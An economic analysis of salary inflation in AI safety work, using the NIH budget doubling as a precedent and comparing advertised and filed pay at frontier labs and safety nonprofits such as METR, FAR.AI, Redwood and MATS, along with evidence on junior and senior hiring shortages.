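The Biomedical Research and Development Price Index tracks the cost of what NIH money pays for, such as researchers' salaries, supplies and equipment. The NIH budget grew by 76% after adjustment for consumer prices, but by 66% after adjustment for this index. Research inputs therefore became about 6% more expensive relative to consumer goods, which took up 13% of the real increase. This price effect is much smaller than the first-year figures for an inelastic market would suggest, and closer to David and Hall's long-run estimate.

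Even the 6% may overstate what the doubling did. Between 2004 and 2007, when the budget barely grew, its real value fell 6.6% measured against consumer prices and 10.9% measured against the biomedical index. If both figures start from the same year, research costs outpaced consumer prices by about 1.6% a year after the doubling, compared with 1.2% a year during it. The doubling could still have caused the later gap if employers were slow to grant raises or unable to take them back. But it seems at least as likely that much of the gap came from other causes, such as rising pay for highly educated people generally, which would count as imported inflation in the terms used for AI safety.

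The grants changed much more than the price index did. The table gives figures for new R01 grants, the standard NIH award to a scientist who runs a laboratory.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average grant | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

From 1997 to 2003 the number of new grants rose by 30% and their average size by 59%. A larger grant can pay for more staff and equipment as well as higher prices, so treating the cost of a grant as the price of research could wrongly attribute most of the money to inflation. A price index avoids this error by excluding changes in the amount of staff and equipment bought. AI safety has no such index, which is one reason its salary inflation is so hard to measure.

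Laboratory heads mostly used the money to hire postdocs, researchers who have a doctorate but no permanent post. The number of postdocs grew quickly, while the number of laboratory heads hardly changed. Much of the growth came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained outside the US. So the supply of junior researchers was fairly elastic, helped by immigration, but the supply of senior positions was not. Freeman and Van Reenen expected only 20 to 30% of postdocs in the 2000s to find a job in academic research, compared with about three-quarters in the 1970s.

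When growth stopped, the scientists who had entered during the boom were still in the field. The success rate for R01 grant applications fell from 35% in 2003 to 24% in 2006 for experienced applicants, and from about 21% to 15% for first-time applicants. Scientists responded by applying more often. Successful applicants needed 1.7 submissions per new grant in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007, and the extra writing and reviewing took time away from research. The NIH also cut the number of principal investigators in its own laboratories by 9%.

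This squeeze can happen without any budget cut, because a field needs fewer new people once it stops growing. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, loses 5% of them every year, and wants to grow to 1,500 in five years. It has to hire 150 to 170 people a year, 100 to grow and the rest to replace those who leave. Once it reaches 1,500 and stops growing, it needs only 75 a year. Anyone who began a doctorate at the height of the hiring would finish it in a much worse job market. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that such prospects deter young people from science, which would make the next expansion more expensive.

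It is unclear how much more science the doubling produced. Biomedical publications from US laboratories kept growing at their earlier pace after 1999. Freeman and Van Reenen warn that nobody knows what would have happened without the money, and that publication counts ignore quality. They think a slower increase would probably have achieved more, because opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Their shorter account, *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that costs rise less when funding grows gradually, because people have time to train or move.

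### Paying for more scientists

To address the wage problem, Romer proposed that the government pay to increase the supply of scientists. Subsidising the demand for research relies on higher pay to draw students into science, and he doubted that universities would respond by training many more of them. He suggested grants to universities that increase their number of science graduates, and fellowships that graduate students could use at a university of their choice. All employers would then have more scientists to hire, and pay would tend to fall instead of rising.

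But when Noailly, Webbink and Jacobs examined a similar proposal for the Netherlands in *Should the government stimulate enrolment in science and engineering studies?*, they found that most students who begin a science or engineering degree there do not end up working in research. If one in three did, a subsidy would have to support three additional students for each additional researcher. They also found no sign of the shortage that worried politicians, and scientists and engineers had become less scarce since 1996.

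The NIH episode also complicates Romer's case, because American biology had plenty of trained people by 2003 and training still more would have increased competition for grants and permanent jobs. His proposal makes most sense when employers have money and open positions but can't find qualified people, and it does much less for a field that is short of experienced people to lead the work.

### How well the comparison fits AI safety

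The US government accounted for about half of research spending, on average, during the years Goolsbee studied. Its share was probably larger for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose pay was among the most responsive. Donors to AI safety employ a tiny fraction of the people who can train or test large models, so his estimate of 0.22 is far too high for general machine-learning staff. It is probably too low for specialists whom hardly anyone outside the safety field wants to hire.

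The earlier formula for residual supply allows a rough conversion to other market shares. A residual elasticity of 3.5 for a buyer with half the market is consistent with a total supply elasticity anywhere from 0 to 1.75, depending on how readily other employers give people up. For a buyer with 2% of the market, doubling the budget raises pay by less than 1% at either extreme. For a buyer with the whole market, it raises pay by 29% if the total supply elasticity is 1.75 and by 100% if it is 0. The precedent therefore gives a fairly precise estimate for engineers but a very imprecise one for specialists, whom donors have most reason to worry about.

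Crowding out matters less to a donor who cares only about safety if the new hires come from commercial work such as building chatbots. The gain is much smaller if they come from a university group or government institute working on the same problem.

Imported inflation will also make the effect of donations hard to measure. Goolsbee could compare physicists with civil engineers to separate the effect of federal money from a general boom. A similar study of AI safety would compare safety specialists with machine-learning engineers of similar skill, but this would be harder because frontier labs hire both.

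## Pay at frontier labs and at safety nonprofits

Frontier labs and safety nonprofits around San Francisco advertise for many of the same people, and most of their job advertisements give a salary range. The range normally covers only base salary. Total compensation also includes bonuses, benefits and equity (shares in the employer). A nonprofit has no shares to give, so it can match a lab's base salary and still offer far less in total.

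### Base salaries for safety researchers

The labs' own safety teams have the most comparable jobs. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* job involves designing experiments on whether models do what people intend. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* covers similar work, such as training a model to get around Anthropic's safety techniques to test them. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role focuses on preventing harmful actions by AI agents and requires no earlier safety experience. OpenAI advertised three more safety research posts in June and July 2026.

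The nearest equivalent at a nonprofit is "member of technical staff" at METR. METR mainly wants people in this job to run its tests on new models and improve its testing software (METR, 2026).

| Employer | Post | Month in 2026 | Base salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment | November | $295,000–500,000 | $397,500 |
| OpenAI | Agent safety | September | $380,000–500,000 | $440,000 |
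| OpenAI | Safety oversight | July | $380,000–500,000 | $440,000 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment research | June | $295,000–445,000 | $370,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment oversight | June | $250,000–445,000 | $347,500 |
| Anthropic | Alignment science | March | $350,000–500,000 | $425,000 |
| METR | Member of technical staff | June | $285,548–503,116 | $394,332 |

The midpoints of the six lab posts average $403,000, only 2% more than METR's $394,000, and METR's maximum is slightly higher than any of the labs'. These figures support the promise on METR's *Careers* page of "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs". *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security*, by the data vendor Thinknum, gives a similar average of $398,077 for open vacancies on OpenAI's Safety Systems team.

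These salaries are high even for the AI industry. A job board's copy of Anthropic's listing, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), gives a median of $300,000 for the 89 research engineer posts on the board that disclosed pay.

The 2% difference is approximate because a salary range doesn't show where in it a particular person will fall. METR's range covers a wide group. When it merged its research jobs into one in March 2026, it asked for anywhere from 2 to 10 years of research experience, according to the job site Hirebase. METR will also consider paying "much higher than this stated range" to exceptional researchers. Its current post prioritizes software engineering over research science, so the people it hires may differ from those who join a lab's alignment team.

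### METR's pay since 2024

In 2024 METR advertised research scientist jobs at $158,000 to $365,000 and offered research engineers more. In December 2025 it advertised for a *Research Stream Lead* to lead a team. In March 2026 it combined applications for all these posts into a single job.

| Date | Post at METR | Base salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–365,000 | $261,500 |
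| 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–420,000 | $300,000 |
| December 2025 | Research stream lead | $250,000–450,000 | $350,000 |
| March 2026 | Member of technical staff, research | $250,000–450,000 | $350,000 |
| June 2026 | Member of technical staff | $285,548–503,116 | $394,332 |

Pay rose by 51% in about two years from the first row to the last, but by 31% from the 2024 research engineer role, which is the closer comparison for a job that mostly involves building and running tests. The bottom of the engineers' range rose by 59% and the top by only 20%. METR was already offering very high salaries in 2024, when it advertised for a manager of evaluation production at up to $555,000.

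The change from December to March is hard to interpret. The range stayed the same, but METR began applying it to researchers in general as well as team leaders. This could have meant a large raise for researchers who don't lead a team, or METR may have planned to pay them near the bottom of the range.

The best like-for-like comparison is between March and June 2026, when METR raised the pay range for the merged job by about 13%. The job still changed somewhat, since METR wanted people who could manage other researchers in March but emphasized carrying out tests and writing software by June. If managers normally earn more, METR's pay for a given kind of person rose by more than 13%. The higher range still applied in August, when METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* listed it as $286,000 to $503,000.

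OpenAI's midpoint for alignment posts has also risen, by 39% since July 2024, when the company offered an alignment engineer $200,000 to $370,000. Anthropic advertised a range of $280,000 to $600,000 for a *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* in April 2024. By March 2026 it had raised the minimum by 25% and cut the maximum, which left the midpoint 3% lower. METR's 31% increase for engineers falls between the changes at the two labs, so METR could have raised its pay by this much simply to keep up with OpenAI.

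METR also seems to have chosen a more expensive standard for pay. An open invitation to apply, which dates from January 2023 and was still in METR's job feed in 2026, describes pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area "(excluding equity)". The careers page now compares METR's base salaries with those of the top AI labs. An organisation that sets pay this way has a reason to raise its own salaries whenever OpenAI or Anthropic raises theirs.

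METR can keep to the rule only while donors pay for it. It relies on donations and one small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted money from AI companies, according to *METR*, a profile on a job board. It took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, so it had room for raises. METR probably based its target salary on lab pay, and how soon it could pay that much probably depended on donations.

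### Operations, security and other nonprofits

Research jobs at METR pay at the high end of the nonprofit scale. MATS, which runs a training fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, is also in Berkeley. Its *Research Manager* (2026) lists a salary of $130,000 to $180,000 there, or £85,000 to £130,000 in London, and up to $200,000 for senior managers. The $155,000 midpoint of the Berkeley range is only 39% of METR's, though the jobs aren't equivalent, because research managers support fellows' projects and need only two to five years of experience.

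Operations pay at METR varies widely. In 2024 METR offered $209,000–276,000 for its *Head of Operations* and $275,000–315,000 for its *Head of People*, who oversees hiring and staff matters, or about $180,000–240,000 if the Head of People was less senior. In late 2026 its ranges ran from $153,000–215,000 for an IT systems engineer to $492,000–578,000 for a chief information security officer.

Security specialists cost METR more than most of its researchers do. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, an August 2026 post for investigating incidents inside frontier labs, offers $402,048 to $578,583. Banks, cloud companies and governments also want people who can investigate a break-in, and OpenAI's security vacancies average $407,500 in Thinknum's data. With so many other employers hiring, larger grants to METR would hardly change the salaries these specialists can get.

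### Actual pay in tax filings

Form 990 shows what nonprofits have paid, but only for some staff and after a long delay. METR's 2024 return, in ProPublica's public database of these filings under *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists 11 paid people, at a time when METR had about 20 staff.

Six of the 11 have the title of technical staff. They earned between $145,000 and $268,000, with a median of about $227,000. The median is 87% of the midpoint METR advertised for research scientists in the same year, and 76% of the midpoint for engineers. Some of the six may have worked for only part of 2024 or joined when salaries were lower. Employers also leave room at the top of a range for candidates they seldom find. If METR's staff still earn 76% to 87% of the advertised midpoint, the typical salary in 2026 is between $298,000 and $342,000, not $394,000.

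Counting only the pay that came directly from METR would underestimate these salaries. Six of the 11 people named on its Form 990 received part of their pay from a related organisation, which the form lists in a separate column. That column accounts for 31% of their combined pay. METR's founder, for example, received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from the related organisation.

In August 2026, METR's newest available return was still the one for 2024, which includes none of the raises described above. If donations increase sharply in 2027, the first returns covering a full year of the new money may not be public before late 2028.

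The broadest collection of such figures is in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025). MATS was reviewing its own salaries and wanted a comparison, so Kidd gathered disclosed pay for 2019 to 2023 at many AI safety organisations and at others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The most common salary in 2023 was about $178,000. Kidd thinks the data follow a lognormal distribution, in which most values lie close together and a few much higher ones raise the average above the most common value.

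His figure doesn't measure what a safety researcher earns, because his list includes managers and Open Philanthropy's employees. It also leaves out many junior staff, because the returns name only officers, directors and certain highly paid employees. He argues that the missing salaries below $100,000 hardly affect the yearly medians because the rest of the data fit the expected curve so well. That is plausible for small groups where nearly everyone is on the return, but a larger organisation's return may also omit many people who earn more than $100,000.

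Kidd also found that organisations of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles. He suspects that the better-funded ones pay more. If so, part of a grant goes into raises that the market didn't require, much as Dutch companies shared their wage subsidy with research staff. But some of the difference could arise because people with the same job title have very different experience.

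### Shares and bonuses at the labs

Every lab job advertised in the first table comes with equity, which is usually worth more than the salary. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2026) cites.

A few very large awards can distort an average like this. If 40 of the 4,000 people received $30 million each, the other 3,960 would still average $1.2 million. If 100 did, the rest would average about $770,000, still nearly twice the midpoint of the base range.

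Anthropic's costs are of the same order. The company spent an average of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.28 million a year, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), which takes its figures from the company's updated prospectus. The average covers all staff, including sales and administrative staff, whom labs probably pay less than researchers.

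The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary are unusually useful because they separate wages from shares. The Guardian obtained the figures, which are also in IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). In 2025 the subsidiary's 110 employees received £87 million in wages and £168 million in equity, so equity made up 66% of their pay. Average pay was £2.3 million, up from £1.1 million the year before, and AI researchers were paid the most.

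The wages alone come to £791,000 per person, or a little over $1 million, which is much more than OpenAI's advertised base salaries. Bonuses are a likely reason. In August 2025 OpenAI gave research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars each, according to the Israeli business site CTech. A year with large bonuses is a poor guide to normal pay, but it shows that the labs' cash advantage can be larger than the posted ranges suggest.

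For a mid-career researcher, pay at a particular grade is more relevant than a company-wide average. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates pay for the middle grades of OpenAI researchers from Levels.fyi, where employees report their pay, and treats about $1 million a year as typical. Senior researchers at Google DeepMind generally earn $500,000 to $2 million, according to 钟's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026). Both figures are rough, but they agree fairly well with the averages from the companies' accounts.

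### The offers of 2025

In July 2025 Meta was recruiting for a new laboratory, and the press reported that it had offered leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI confirmed Meta was making offers, and that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value such people create. It also reports that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

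These accounts are compatible if the $100 million was mostly shares that the recruit would receive over several years. Spread over four years, it comes to $25 million a year. 钟 mentions larger sums, up to $300 million over four years, but warns that such numbers are inflated. Kabir writes that a researcher with a Meta package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026, after one year. If most of that package was in shares due in later years, the researcher probably collected only a small part of it.

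The spending did not increase Meta's research staff. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to data from the firm People in AI cited by 宁.

Epoch AI explains pay at this level with the superstar effect, the economist Sherwin Rosen's theory of how a small edge in ability can lead to a huge difference in earnings. The effect requires that one person's work can reach a very large market, and that a larger number of slightly worse people cannot replace the best one. Film actors meet both conditions, but truck drivers meet neither, since each serves one customer at a time and two average drivers can easily do more than one excellent driver. US pay data fit the theory. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

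Researchers at frontier labs also seem to meet both conditions. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, and the same few models serve all of them, so one researcher's improvement can reach everyone at once. More researchers are a poor substitute for better ones because labs have only enough compute for a limited number of large experiments. In Epoch AI's example, a lab can run ten at a time. The best researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, since they end up with the same two insights.

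Anthropic's revenue can illustrate the effect of market size. It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. If a researcher's ideas add 0.1% more to revenue than the next-best candidate's would, that edge was worth about $2.6 million in the 2025 period and $33 million in the 2026 period, with no change in the researcher's ability. Revenue isn't profit, so the lab would pay less than this, but the most it could sensibly offer has grown roughly in line with revenue.

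Charities have almost no influence on these salaries. If every AI safety donor stopped giving tomorrow, the researchers would still be worth just as much to Anthropic or Meta. For a nonprofit that wants to hire them, salary inflation is almost entirely imported. Its work may also reach a huge number of people, for instance if every lab adopts its method for testing models, but it earns nothing from them that it could use to pay its staff.

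The theory doesn't account for everything. Epoch AI points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competing labs have not run, and that many of them manage teams. Labs may also overestimate how much the best people matter. There is no good measure of a researcher's quality, so nobody can check how small the differences are, and some of the highest-paid people could be far better than their colleagues.

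Competition between labs pushes offers up further. 宁 thinks a company bids according to what it would lose if a rival hired the person, so the extra pay goes to people with whatever skill is scarcest at the moment. That pay could collapse when another skill becomes the bottleneck or when the big technology companies run short of cash. Epoch AI expects superstar pay to grow instead, because more people will use AI and experienced researchers will direct large numbers of AI agents. Both forecasts depend mainly on whether AI revenue keeps up with investment, and neither depends on philanthropy.

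Someone who earns 30 times as much as a colleague may be only slightly better at the job, so a nonprofit that loses such a person to Meta might find a replacement who is nearly as good for an ordinary salary. How well that works depends on the project. Several good researchers can divide up a large set of tests, but they may not be able to replace one person with an unusual sense of which experiments are worth running.

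### The gap for a mid-career researcher

Few safety researchers will get an offer like Meta's, so ordinary lab pay is the more relevant comparison. The table uses $403,000, the average midpoint of the six lab posts, as the lab's base salary. The first and last rows use Epoch AI's figure of $1 million for total lab compensation. The middle row adds OpenAI's average share award of $1.5 million to the base salary. The last row assumes a nonprofit that pays $200,000, the most a senior research manager can earn at MATS.

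| Comparison | Nonprofit salary | Lab total | Gap in base salary | Gap in total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and a typical lab researcher | $394,000 | $1,000,000 | $9,000 | $606,000 |
| METR and a lab researcher with OpenAI's average share award | $394,000 | $1,903,000 | $9,000 | $1,509,000 |
| Nonprofit paying $200,000 and a typical lab researcher | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $203,000 | $800,000 |

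This comparison leaves out benefits because they are fairly similar at frontier labs and safety nonprofits. METR matches retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary and offers extras such as $15,000 a year for taxis and $7,500 for wellness. OpenAI also matches retirement contributions, provides daily meals and pays for insurance.

Base salary accounts for less than 2% of the gap in total compensation between frontier labs and METR, and equity and bonuses account for the rest. For the nonprofit that pays $200,000, base salary accounts for a quarter of the gap. METR's claim to be competitive is true of METR but can't be generalized to safety nonprofits. If METR's staff actually earn $298,000 to $342,000, the gap in base salary grows to between $61,000 and $105,000, assuming labs pay the midpoints of their salary ranges.

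OpenAI's British accounts distinguish equity from cash. At the exchange rate IT之家 used, METR's midpoint is about £299,000, so the average employee of OpenAI's British subsidiary earned about £2 million more. Equity made up 76% of the difference and cash 24%. The average covers all kinds of employees in a year of exceptional bonuses, so the cash share is probably lower in a normal year. A candidate who cares only about cash could still find the lab's offer much better than METR's, even though the posted ranges are nearly identical.

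The equity part of the gap changes with share prices. If the $597,000 that a typical lab researcher gets on top of base salary were all in Anthropic shares, valued at about $59 each as in the last private funding round, it would be worth $844,000 at the flotation price of $83. The gap with METR would grow from $606,000 to $853,000 with no change in salaries. If the shares instead lost half their original value, the gap would be about $308,000.

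The shares' appeal to a candidate also depends on the lab. A cautious person may treat OpenAI's untraded shares as worth much less than their official value. Anthropic's donation programme makes its shares more attractive to people who plan to give money away. If a newer employee with $597,000 a year in shares pledges a quarter of them, that gives $149,000, and the company matches it. The total of $298,000 would pay the lowest salary in METR's range for technical staff. So a researcher who cares only about reducing risks from AI might reasonably hesitate to leave a lab for a nonprofit.

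Epoch AI puts a university postdoc's salary at around $50,000, so a postdoc who moved to METR would earn more than five times as much, even at the bottom of METR's pay range.

Few donors could afford to match the labs' pay in full. Raising the pay of 20 researchers from METR's midpoint to $1 million each would cost $12 million a year, more than METR's total 2024 spending of $8.2 million. If those 20 would have stayed anyway, all of that money would only raise the price of the same labor.

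## Whether more money has brought in more people

METR's advertised pay has risen by about a third since 2024, and its staff has grown as well. For any nonprofit, the split between the two follows from a simple identity:

growth in staff spending = growth in headcount × growth in cost per head

If staff spending triples while headcount doubles, cost per head rises by a factor of 1.5. This calculation needs staff spending and headcount for two different years, but ProPublica's summaries of tax filings omit headcount, and other databases often give it for only one year.

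The FAR.AI figures below come from Siviq, a database of nonprofit filings. Redwood's wages come from ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, and Redwood's 2022 headcount comes from Intellispect. METR's latest headcount comes from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article.

| Organisation and year | Staff spending | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, 2023 | $932,868 | Not listed |
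| FAR.AI, 2024 | $2,264,469 | 22 |
| Redwood, 2022 | $5,060,767 | 38 |
| Redwood, 2024 | $742,219 | Probably 3 |
| METR, 2024 | $4,080,637 | About 20 |
| METR, August 2026 | No filing yet | 35 |

FAR.AI's totals include payroll taxes and all benefits, while the other two are mostly wages. All three provide only partial evidence of whether more money has brought in more people.

### Three attempts at the calculation

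FAR.AI's staff spending grew by a factor of 2.43 in one year. Its 2023 headcount is missing, and the best substitute is the pay of people who worked there in both years. Lucidodata's *FAR AI INC* lists 2023 pay for three of them, and Siviq lists 2024 pay for the same three. If everyone's pay had risen as much as one of these people's did, and the mix of staff had stayed the same, the missing headcount and the effect of higher pay on spending could be calculated.

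| Person whose pay stands for everyone's | Rise in pay | Implied headcount in 2023 | Share of extra staff spending that is a price effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief operating officer | 14% | 10 | 21% |
| Research scientist | 25% | 11 | 33% |
| Chief executive | 59% | 14 | 63% |

The chief executive's raise is a poor guide to everyone else's, and the 2023 figures may cover only part of a year. The scientist's raise is probably the most relevant, and it implies that FAR.AI nearly doubled its staff and that about a third of the extra staff spending went to higher pay. But this estimate is based on one person, who may also have been promoted.

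The headcount on Form 990 can overstate how many people an organization employed on average, because it includes everyone who received wages at any time in the year. A person who joined in December counts as much as one who worked all twelve months. Six of FAR.AI's 22 employees earned over $100,000 in 2024. The other 16 averaged about $63,000, less than half of what the research scientist made, which suggests that many of them worked for only part of the year. Using the form's headcount, FAR.AI's cost per head was $103,000. If its staff grew steadily from 11 to 22 over the year, the average was 16.5 people, and the cost per head was $137,000.

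Data from an earlier year wouldn't help much because, as FAR.AI explains in *We are committed to transparency*, it spent most of 2022 as a project of another charity, which reported its finances. FAR.AI also uses independent contractors, whose fees appear on a different line from staff spending. If it put a contractor on the payroll, its headcount and staff spending would both rise without anyone new joining the work.

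FAR.AI's income tripled to $24.3 million in 2024, and it saved $15.7 million of that. Its spending rose by $5.8 million, of which 23% went to staff, 24% to grants to other researchers, and 53% to everything else, including computing and events. A donor who compared the growth in income with the growth in staff would therefore greatly overestimate salary inflation.

Redwood shows how a change in the mix of staff can affect the average cost per head. Its wage bill fell by 85% between 2022 and 2024. Three people account for nearly all of the 2024 wages, so anyone else who worked for Redwood that year must have been paid some other way. Going by these figures, headcount fell by 92% and cost per head rose by 86%, from $133,000 to $247,000. Yet the two leaders who stayed throughout earned only 4% more between them in 2024 than in 2022, less than general inflation. Almost all of the rise in cost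 per head came from who left and from how the form counts staff.

Part of the contraction may only reflect staff moving to another employer's accounts. Redwood's 2022 filing includes a head of operations for the shared office Constellation, and in 2023 a related organisation paid part of three officers' salaries. The filings show fairly clearly that salaries didn't fall along with the budget. Redwood took in $12.0 million in 2022 and only $22,000 in 2024, but both leaders' pay stayed within $20 of its 2023 level.

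Redwood's three top officers each earned $56,250 in 2021, the first year on record, and about $274,000 in 2022. They almost certainly drew salaries for only a few months of 2021, so the apparent raise of nearly 400% is misleading.

METR has only one usable filing. Dividing its 2024 wages by about 20 staff gives $204,000 each. Including what a related organisation paid the people named in ProPublica raises this by 11%, to $227,000. METR has since grown to 35 people, and its cost per head has probably risen a good deal too, given the higher salaries it advertises.

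The two organisations that grew did add people as their spending rose, which rules out the extreme case in which money only raises salaries. But the field may have grown by less than they did. One researcher, for example, appears in both Redwood's 2022 filing and METR's 2024 filing. Few of METR's staff seem to have had full-time jobs in technical safety research before they joined, but many had already studied the subject, held internships in it or worked as grantmakers. Whether METR brought them into AI safety depends on how broadly the field is defined.

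### Junior applicants

The field has far more junior applicants than places. People usually enter through a fellowship, and many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will probably finish technical programmes in 2026, and governance programmes may add several hundred more. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships in 2025.

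Pay does not limit the number of junior people who want to enter the field. At an acceptance rate of 3%, a programme with 50 places has nearly 1,700 applications. If a higher stipend brought in 20% more, the programme would have over 300 extra applications but no more fellows, unless it also added places. Candidates do apply to several programmes at once. If a typical candidate sends five applications, the number of separate people is a fifth of the total, which is still several times the number of places.

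Some fellowships may be an exception. They have unfilled places because too few applicants meet their standard, and a better stipend might attract more who do. It's also possible that the suitable people already apply but programmes miss them, because staff with thousands of applications to read can spend only a few minutes on each.

It is much less clear that the field has jobs for all these people when they finish. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If every programme did as well, 1,600 to 2,000 people would enter a field of only a few thousand in a single year. That estimate seems too high, because MATS is among the most selective programmes, some people complete more than one fellowship, and many other programmes are short or remote.

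Job advertisements suggest the same. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counts 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on June 17, 2026, taken directly from their hiring systems. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Eleven of the 69 stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median among those was four years. A one-day count at eight organisations can't be compared directly with a year's worth of fellows, and organisations also fill many jobs without advertising them. But the imbalance is large enough that grants for higher junior salaries would mostly go to people who would have come anyway.

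### Senior researchers

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at nonprofits, labs, think tanks and government bodies. They said nonprofits don't hire more junior researchers because there are too few senior researchers to mentor them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there is money to hire more.

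An organisation in this position hires only people who need little supervision. It also relies heavily on references from researchers it trusts, because it doesn't have time to deal with a bad hire. The interviewees thought a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close guidance.

A shortage of supervisors can limit how many junior staff an organization employs, however many apply and whatever it pays them. Suppose a nonprofit has five supervisors who can each take on three juniors. It can employ at most 15 juniors, and a sixth supervisor would make room for three more. If each junior's work is worth $100,000 a year more to the nonprofit than it costs, the sixth supervisor is worth $300,000 a year plus the value of their own research. If that research is worth $500,000 a year, the nonprofit gains by hiring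 the supervisor at any cost below $800,000 a year.

MATS Research published nothing from the interviews about pay. This is a serious gap, because the calculation above suggests that organisations should be offering supervisors a lot of money, and we can't tell from the interviews whether they have tried. At least some organisations seem not to have tried. People in the field describe research managers as particularly hard to find, yet MATS offers them less than half of what METR offers technical staff. One possible reason is that MATS's managers mainly support fellows' projects, whereas the scarcest people are those who can decide what a whole team should work on.

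Higher pay would not solve every problem the interviewees described. Some of the larger organisations had the capacity to grow but couldn't add posts because of internal headcount limits. Many of the jobs applying safety research to products go to labs' own engineers, who already know the company's systems.

The interviewees also expected AI to make the shortage of senior people worse. Experienced engineers notice when a model has written badly designed code and correct it, whereas junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, more of the new money will be spent on senior researchers, whose numbers grow most slowly, and a given increase in funding will raise salaries more.

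METR is the clearest example of an organisation with money and vacancies. 金融界 reported that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it would ideally be many times larger and can raise the money to grow, but that there aren't enough suitable people. METR was offering up to $503,000 at the time. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage already limits how many questions METR can study, particularly about how models reason internally.

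A typical researcher at a frontier lab makes about $1 million once shares are included, so many of the people METR wants would have to take a large pay cut to accept its salary of $503,000. Their refusal is weak evidence of what they would do at $1 million, so it doesn't prove that money can't solve METR's hiring problem. METR's president, Chris Painter, mentioned that METR doesn't offer shares, but he thought more lab employees might join even without them if governments set up a clear system of AI regulation in which organisations like METR could have an official role as auditors.

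METR accepts free computing from frontier labs but no money from them or their employees. Unless it changes this rule, the shares that Anthropic's staff have pledged can't fund its salaries, though they could fund salaries at other nonprofits that compete with it for researchers.

### Experienced people from other fields

Some evidence suggests that a lack of candidates is not the whole problem. Interviewers in 2026 spoke to 18 professionals trying to move into AI safety and to seven people who lead organisations or help them hire. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in fields including technology, law, government and consulting. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change.

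One organisation had 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said that every round included at least 20 people who immediately looked qualified, yet posts in the field stay open for months. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of written tests and a work trial, for a job managing a small team. Candidates also said that employers judged them partly on how well they knew the AI safety community and its vocabulary, which someone with 20 years in government would have had little chance to learn.

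These accounts probably make the field look worse at hiring than it is. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an article about problems with recruitment, so people with frustrating experiences were more likely to take part. Employers also reported problems, such as AI-written applications and candidates who couldn't talk about the experience on their CVs. One employer found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials.

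The professionals are also not the people METR is short of. Most of them would be candidates for policy, operations or communications jobs, so a surplus of them doesn't relieve the shortage of people who can lead research on how models reason. But organisations say they are short of senior operations staff too, and on that point the two accounts conflict. The usual explanation is that applicants have either experience or knowledge of the field, but not both. Higher pay might attract more experienced applicants, but it wouldn't teach them about AI safety.

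### The meaning of "talent constrained"

People in AI safety often call the field "talent constrained", meaning that a lack of suitable people holds it back more than a lack of money. An economist would find this odd, because a company that can't find enough engineers at $200,000 can offer $250,000. A buyer who says there is a shortage usually means that the price is higher than they want to pay. On this view, an organisation with money and empty posts should raise salaries until it fills them.

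The usual reply is that nonprofits already pay more for someone they really want if they think it will win them over. METR is willing to exceed its posted range for exceptional researchers, which is consistent with this. If offers are already as high as they usefully can be, more money for salaries would only go to people who were coming anyway.

The reply holds only for people the organisation has already identified. A researcher at a lab who sees a posted range and never applies doesn't get the chance to negotiate, and neither does a student who is deciding what to specialise in. An organisation can believe it has never lost a candidate over pay while its salaries put off people it has never heard of. It may also have to give all its existing staff a raise to win one candidate, which would make the economist's advice much more expensive than that one salary.

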